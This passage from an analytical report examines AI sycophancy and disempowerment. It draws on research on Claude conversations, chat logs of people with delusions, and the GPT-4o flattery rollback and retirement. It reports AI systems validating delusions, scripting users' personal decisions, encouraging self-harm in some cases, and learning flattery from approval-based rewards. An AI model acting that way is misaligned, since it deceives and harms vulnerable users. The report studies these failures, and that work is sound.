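These checks can't show how accurate the 0.076% rate of severe cases is. That rate amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If the model had wrongly rated as severe just 0.5% of the conversations that passed, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. Some errors are known, such as counting people who made Claude call *them* "Master" as treating Claude as a superior. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

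### Users who got what they asked for

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too strongly with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. Some users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that they were under surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". It also claimed to know things that nobody could know, most often what another person was thinking or feeling. In most of these conversations, users built on Claude's agreement and the claims escalated.

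When value judgments were at stake, Claude often called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In cases of potential action distortion, Claude typically wrote complete scripts. It wrote romantic messages, told users how many hours to wait before sending them, and wrote the next one when the user came back. Some users regretted sending such messages and wrote, "it wasn't me."

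These users asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic stresses that they were not passive victims of manipulation, and describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

Claude's behaviour therefore fitted these users' expressed preferences well. If it harmed them, the mismatch was with their values or considered interests. Personalisation based on requests would not have helped them, because they resemble the third user in the earlier bluntness example, who asks for a 2 but would benefit from an 8.

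Users' ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of all ratings were positive, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users have a reason to complain when a message they sent goes wrong, but if they come to believe in a conspiracy theory, they think Claude has helped. Users therefore seem to notice some distorted actions but not distorted beliefs, which weakens the product-quality view.

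This evidence is limited because people chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. The finding about value judgments is the weakest because the researchers never found a confirmed case to test its classifier on. However, approval was higher for potentially disempowering conversations in every subject area, so the difference wasn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

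### What the training signal rewards

Developers can train on the scores that a preference model gives to responses instead of on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the best from increasingly large sets of these answers. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share among its choices should have grown with the size of the set.

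The share barely changed, so a developer using this preference model would not correct the problem but would be unlikely to make it much worse. Williams and colleagues did make it much worse when they trained a model directly on simulated users' approval.

The test also shows how debatable the label "disempowering" can be. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten and has a report due that afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' grader marked the first answer as disempowering, but the preference model scored it at 0.84 and the second at −0.14.

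Many people would agree with the preference model, since this user wanted to be spared a decision and the stakes were low. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone is not always a problem, and that the approval ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. An assistant that handed back every decision would create a new mismatch with people who have good reason to delegate. It is much easier to argue that the severe cases, such as confirming a user's belief that they are under surveillance, are harms.

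### Why the rate rose

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. But the rate rose over several months instead of jumping on the release date, so the new models probably don't fully explain the increase.

People also gave feedback on more conversations about personal subjects, where the rate is higher. This can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which would fit a change in users better than a change in Claude's behaviour. However, the data can't separate the two.

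Another possibility is that Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, so complaints about bad code made up less of the sample. By a rough calculation, this could account for a slight rise but probably not a sharp one. The share of negative ratings fell from 24.3% in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the only cause was fewer complaints about other things, 1,000 rated conversations would have shrunk to about 904. The share of any group that stayed the same size would then have been about 11% larger, so a rate of 4% would have risen to 4.4%.

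These figures describe people who chose to give feedback, so they don't show that disempowerment became more common among Claude's users in general.

### Logs from people who reported delusions

A random sample of conversations contains few of the worst cases and only a fragment of each. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead studied the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One of them had died by suicide. Some of the 19 answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions.

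The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviors and had one of Google's Gemini models apply them to every message. Its labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 78% of the time in a sample of 560, but agreement was much lower for some labels.

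At least 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. They discouraged violence in response to only 17% of the 82 messages about it. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in another.

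One participant's log shows how customisation can contribute to a delusion. This person engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot and asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". The user had replaced a safer default that did not suit them. On the product-quality view, users should be better off when they can adjust an assistant to their tastes, but this person's adjustments helped sustain the delusion.

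Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may encourage excessive use. The reverse could also be true, because people enjoying a long conversation may be more likely to express affection.

The logs are strong evidence that chatbots endorsed and elaborated delusions, and journalists corroborated the real events described in some of them. They are much weaker evidence about causes. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so there is no comparison group of similar people whose chatbots flattered them just as much and who came to no harm. We also can't tell from the logs who would have become deluded without a chatbot. Moore and colleagues say that their labels also apply to behaviour in ordinary conversations and can't be used to identify a delusional conversation.

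A later collection has more cases but similar limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and judged that 102 involved delusions. Some of the reports were second-hand. Neither collection can show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for all ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small share of them is a large number of people.

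| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The first two rows describe distress that users expressed, and many of those users would have been ill or suicidal whether or not they used ChatGPT. The third row comes closer to measuring an effect of the assistant, but OpenAI doesn't report whether attached users were worse off as a result.

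OpenAI also warns that these estimates may change substantially. It compares the difficulty to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In the same publication, OpenAI estimates that, compared with the August version, its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. In a separate comparison, clinicians found between 39% and 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

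These results support the product-quality view, because OpenAI identified faults in its default and greatly reduced them within months. But the company itself defined the desired behaviour, measured it and published the results. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, and better replies don't necessarily mean users recovered sooner.

Customers may give companies little reason to make such improvements. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. When OpenAI tested the summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The summaries are therefore unlikely to drive customers away or attract them.

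The company's role raises a similar problem in the Claude study. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Anthropic, and an Anthropic model rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant. The researchers published unflattering results, which counts somewhat in their favour, and they released their classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the work. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations, which Anthropic keeps private for good reason.

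### A low rate among a great many people

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem by imagining a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

Another chatbot would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion if they occurred at the same rate as in Claude's conversations. This hypothetical figure assumes that the other chatbot's users and behaviour resemble Claude's. It counts conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, not people who came to harm.

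Someone who holds the product-quality view can point out that more than 99.9% of conversations had no severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was also greatest in a few subjects, where a company could add safeguards. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in many bad events, and societies accept medicines with known side effects because the benefits outweigh them. The study didn't measure how often Claude helped people see their situation more clearly.

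On the safety view, the absolute number matters because each case may involve a person losing money or a relationship. A daily total of 76,000 would be almost 28 million a year. The comparison with medicines also has a weakness, because regulators require trials and side-effect reports for medicines, while the people in these conversations often approved of the answers that put them at risk.

The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not observe how severe cases were distributed among users, which determines how many people they affect. If everyone had ten conversations a week and severe cases occurred at random, about a third of users would have at least one within a year (1 − 0.99924⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.33), though their exposure would be brief. If all the severe cases instead belonged to people whose every conversation was severe, only 0.076% of users would ever have one.

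The second pattern is probably closer to the truth, since severe cases were associated with vulnerability and dependence, and the people Moore and colleagues studied returned to their chatbots hundreds of times. If so, the problem is mainly serious harm to individuals. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mostly on single exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop over time.

The milder cases may matter more for structural risk, especially the gradual loss of human influence. For each kind of distortion, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations had mild potential, or roughly 1.4 to 2 million a day for the imagined chatbot. But "mild" includes a user asking whether to send a message now, which people have always asked their friends.

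The logs also don't record what people would have done without the AI. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend who had also heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did, which suggests that the friend would have been less flattering on average. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, people who consulted an ordinary chatbot about everyday decisions made smaller errors than they did without one.

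Researchers could fill several of these gaps by following the same people across many conversations and asking them months later how things turned out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella showed that outsiders can collect whole chat histories with users' consent. But if only 0.076% of users were severely affected, their 1,252 participants would include about one of them. Only the developers have enough users to study this group in detail, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities.

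## Two changes to ChatGPT's default and how users responded

Two episodes in 2025 give some evidence of whether a developer will correct the faults that conversation records can reveal in its assistant. In April, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found cold, and then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

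### How approval led to flattery

OpenAI published two accounts of the April episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

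To see how harmless changes can combine in this way, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not given the real weights in either account.

| Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

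Two changes that each add ten percentage points to the weight on approval would pass if tested separately, because the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one at 30%. Together they raise the weight to 40%, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tested the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease. It now calls this the wrong decision.

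The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Two readings of the rollback

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) read the episode as a product-quality problem. He compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". On this reading, the system worked because users complained, the company listened, and the faulty version was the default for only a few days. OpenAI had not wanted a flattering model either, since its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

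The argument that the mismatch is a safety problem starts with two occasions when user approval misled OpenAI about what served people. In training, the new reward signal did not improve the model, and before launch, the test did not expose the fault. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

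The test and the complaints may both have reflected users' views accurately. Suppose most people slightly prefer the new version, but one in a thousand dislikes it enough to complain. A test with 10,000 users would include about ten such people, too few to affect the average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would reach 500,000 such people. Public complaints can therefore reveal a fault that doesn't show up in average approval, but only if the fault is obvious to somebody, and a smaller increase in flattery might have caused no outcry.

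The rollback also restored the previous version of GPT-4o, with whatever faults it already had. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a passage quoted by Willison that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it did not specify which version. Most of the identifiable chats in Moore and colleagues' study of delusions were also with GPT-4o. Users and the company quickly corrected a sudden change for the worse, but this is weak evidence that they would correct a fault that had been there all along.

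OpenAI drew a lesson about product design. It wrote that, with so many users in different cultures, "a single default can't capture every preference", and it promised a choice of default personalities and easier ways to adjust the assistant. But the flattery arose because OpenAI had trained the model towards answers that people approved of, not because users' tastes differed. The new settings would help people who hate flattery, but people who enjoy it could use them to get more.

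### Whether behaviour problems now block a launch

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide. It measured hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) mainly to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and users liked the new version. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. In principle, a quality team's concerns can now stop a launch, as a safety team's already could.

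Outsiders can see only part of how OpenAI has applied the commitment. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reports that when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it announced that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy by then. But comparing each version only with the one before can miss a gradual drift. If a test can't detect a rise of less than two points, ten updates that each add one point will all pass, leaving the model ten points more sycophantic.

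The October 2026 update to free ChatGPT is a more direct test, because OpenAI released it despite the rise in factual errors. OpenAI had promised to consider reliability, among other concerns. It may have kept that promise by weighing the errors and accepting them, especially as the August model had made even more. But the release shows that a worse result on one of these concerns doesn't automatically stop a launch. A company also has little reason to publicise the launches it blocks, so the public may not see the cases in which the commitment worked.

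### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed it and several other models from the consumer product on the day GPT-5 arrived. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), Willison explains that OpenAI did this because the menu of models confused people, and many had stayed with GPT-4o and missed a year of improvements. GPT-5 was meant to select a suitable model for each request so that users didn't have to.

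| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI introduces GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o without a transition period |
| 8 August 2025 | Sam Altman, its chief executive, promises to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o is back in the menu for all paying users |
| 15 August 2025 | OpenAI announces a warmer GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1, with a warmer default and more personality settings |
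| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The reversal took about a day. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models they relied on had been a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, intending to add small touches such as "Good question" without making it flattering. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that this version also drew complaints. Altman responded that users should be able to customise ChatGPT's style much more.

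Some of the anger was about things other than personality. The component that chose a model for each request was broken for part of the first day, and Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Willison that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reports that users also complained about short replies and about reaching their usage limits too quickly.

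### What the protesters wanted

On the product-quality view, the August episode is a success because customers complained about a new default and got the old one back. On the safety view, it is a warning because they demanded a model that critics had criticized for flattering users, and OpenAI had presented its replacement as less sycophantic. Which view fits the episode better depends largely on why people wanted GPT-4o.

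In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people had named their assistant and did not believe it could survive on another model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

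Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could give two reasons. None of these categories is a demand for flattery. People may have valued GPT-4o's warmth or its help with fiction and put up with its agreeableness, or the agreeableness may have been part of what felt like warmth. We can't tell which from these posts, because they were written to win a public argument.

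The protesters were also few. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Even the larger group was equivalent to about one user in 110,000. The posts show that some people cared intensely, but not what users in general preferred.

Both studies use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving a product that gets worse (exit) and complaining about it (voice). Competition works mainly through exit. Lai found few posts about moving to another service. Wu found that only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to analyse were mainly about alternatives, and that 28% of those that gave a reason said nothing else was an adequate replacement. These figures probably understate exit, because people who had already left had less reason to post under the hashtag. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025)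 links the company's reversal to customers cancelling.

People who believe their companion exists only on one company's model won't switch to a rival for a better assistant, so they can only pressure that company. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and considers it a governance risk. She recommends ways to soften the loss of a model, such as archives, optional access to old models, or tools for carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model.

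Attachment could also make a harmful model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of OpenAI's models, cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The model need not intend this. If training on approval produces a model that people love, they will defend it whether or not it is good for them. In a November 2025 post that Wu quotes, an OpenAI employee known online as roon harshly criticized GPT-4o, calling it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon.

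But removing a model abruptly can also do harm. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the change on TikTok. She argued that ChatGPT should be more careful about questions such as whether to leave a partner, but that losing this advice without warning could harm people who already relied on it. Platformer concluded that companies should give users several months' notice, except where a model could cause catastrophic harm.

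In September 2025, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had selected. People who had paid to keep GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it. OpenAI was treating the choice of model for those subjects as a safety matter, and many protesters objected to this.

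### The retirement of GPT-4o

In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. This is the best evidence for the product-quality view in either episode, because the company had apparently given nearly everyone a default they would accept within six months.

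The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted. Free users could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying and the 0.1% was a share of all users, about 2% of those who could choose the model did so on a given day. People also tend to stay with an app's default, so low use of another option doesn't prove that they prefer the default.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, according to Wu, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. That counts against the claim that firms will always supply what attached users demand. However, OpenAI justified the retirement by citing low use and better replacements, not any harm GPT-4o had done. The same reasoning would justify keeping a flattering model that remained popular.

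### Whether people use the settings and whether they work

GPT-5 brought the choice of personalities that OpenAI had promised in April. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5, Its 'Most Useful Model Yet'* reports that the first four were called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. People still protested the loss of the earlier model, so a supportive preset was evidently no substitute for it. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) announced three more personalities, Professional, Candid and Quirky, and new names for the earlier ones. The company also began to test separate controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji use. ChatGPT could now offer to save a preference when it noticed a user asking for a certain tone, which might reach people who never open the settings.

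OpenAI did not say in that announcement or in the retirement notice how many people change these settings. Two pieces of evidence suggest that defaults are powerful. Willison observed that many users stayed with GPT-4o for a year, and *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a complaint from someone who had found the option to restore older models "buried in settings".

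People who dislike flattery do try to remove it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for terms related to sycophancy and collected about 144,000 posts and comments from the second half of 2025. By a rough keyword count, 8% of the discussion was about custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user reported doing everything the product-quality view expects of a customer: testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, setting it to challenge faulty reasoning, and switching to a rival, Grok.

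But the researchers had searched for people already discussing the problem, so the 8% can't be applied to ChatGPT's users in general. About 10% of the forum discussion was positive towards sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% was negative. Some of those who welcomed it were isolated or coping with trauma, and they said the assistant's validation had helped them cope. Noshin and colleagues therefore advise against eliminating such behaviour entirely. Yet users in the same forum identified isolated people as the most likely to become dependent on it, so an affirming setting may pose the greatest risk to the people who most want it.

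Instructions that people write themselves don't always work. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) tested 65 custom instructions that Reddit users had shared, all about how ChatGPT should find or present information. A second model wrote questions designed to make GPT-5 Chat break each instruction, and it flagged apparent failures for 85% of the instructions. Two human reviewers agreed on a violation in only 22% of the flagged conversations, and at least one of them saw a violation in 48%. Because the questions were designed to cause failures, sometimes unfairly, these figures don't show how often instructions fail in daily use.

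The confirmed failures often involved elaborate instructions, such as giving short answers only to questions in brackets. The model also tended to follow the latest message when it conflicted with a standing instruction. This is usually sensible, since someone who asks for three paragraphs probably wants three. But it would weaken an instruction such as "challenge me when I'm wrong", because a user who wants reassurance in the moment can get it by asking.

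OpenAI claims that GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions better, and demonstrated this with a request to always answer in six words, which GPT-5 soon stopped following. Users can check that such an instruction is followed by counting words, but they can't easily check whether an assistant has become less biased towards their own opinions. Most of the new settings concern tone, and in the trials of AI advice, one-sided arguments influenced people more than warmth did. Someone who chooses Efficient may therefore get the same one-sided advice in fewer words. Candid, which OpenAI describes as "direct and encouraging", might do better, and researchers could test this by counting how many of its arguments oppose the user's existing view.

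## How developers, regulators and courts classify the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The same month, it removed persuasion from the list of dangers it measures before releasing a model. There is no sign that one decision caused the other. Such a list determines what a company's safety staff look for and what can delay a launch, so it shows which problems the company treats as dangers and which it treats as ordinary faults. Regulators and courts classify problems in their own ways. All of these classifications are judgments, and changing them doesn't change the size of the risk.

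### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion. A model would have reached the highest risk level, Critical, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI rated the original GPT-4o a medium persuasion risk in 2024, which was low enough for release.

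OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a danger now qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

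An ill-fitting tone clearly fails these criteria. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because it would be severe and might become irreversible, but it is difficult to measure and would build up over years of ordinary use. The criteria suit dangers that leave no time to respond, and they give a company little reason to prepare for one that can be corrected for a long time before it becomes permanent.

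The change drew criticism. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, citing how powerful a model at the old Critical level would be.

However, keeping the old category would probably not have stopped the April update, because persuasion tests measure whether a model can change people's minds, and the flattering GPT-4o mostly agreed with them.

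### Manipulation returns in a second document

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

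OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, where much depends on who is using the model and for what. It is less convincing for a flattering default, which is present before release, when a test for sycophancy could find it.

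The new document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. The rewrite followed a cybersecurity problem, so it gives no reason to expect that persuasion will return to the list.

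OpenAI has meanwhile expanded its behaviour rules on influencing users. The October 2026 Model Spec makes human agency a core value, which means models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This covers much of what the flattering GPT-4o got wrong, though OpenAI's models still fall short of the spec.

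### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model at this level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models whose manipulative powers someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The company presented the addition as part of staying ahead of emerging risks.

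Google DeepMind (2026) later called the level exploratory and described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model steered less explicitly, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what people do. The company tracks both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The frequency of attempts is more relevant to defaults, because an assistant that can manipulate people might never try to, or might try often without being asked.

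The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (v3.1, 17 April 2026) places harmful manipulation in its section on misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. That placement implies a bad actor. A flattering default involves no such person, since the developer did not intend the harm and the user only wanted advice.

Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for persuasion or manipulation because Anthropic limits it to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society. Its change log for the framework (2026)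 records four versions between February and May 2026, and none of the changes described added manipulation.

The policy does address manipulation indirectly. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model could sabotage the institutions relying on it make a strong case that the model won't do so. That case would probably include evidence that the model does not tend to deceive or manipulate users. Here manipulation matters more as a sign of what a model might do elsewhere than as a harm to the user.

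Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second framework, for legal compliance. When Anthropic introduced it in December 2025 for California's new law, the risks it announced did not include manipulation. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* now lists harmful manipulation among the risks that the compliance framework assesses.

| Document | Latest version | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025, with a rewrite reported in August 2026 | Not tracked |
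| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | A systemic risk, without tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | An exploratory capability level, under misuse |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Introduced December 2025 | Now among the risks assessed |

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave manipulation off the risk lists they wrote voluntarily but include it in the ones they wrote for regulators. The most likely explanation is that European rules specifically name manipulation as a risk.

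### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for these companies to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. When the Code appeared, artificialintelligenceact.eu listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

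Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI's summary of the risk omits personalised targeting, the part closest to Bogen's worry about assistants that know their users.

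An ordinary mismatch would not meet this definition, because nobody is trying to distort a user's behaviour by giving overlong answers. The secular and individualist lean that Zhang and colleagues found in 21 models comes closer, because it reaches a large population and most users would not notice it. But it is hard to call the lean strategic unless someone chose it to change minds.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. A developer that found that its assistant was worsening the mental health of a great many users might therefore have to treat this as a systemic risk to public health, even if no one had manipulated them.

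### What Article 5 forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI outright, regardless of the system's size. Two of these bans could apply to an assistant.

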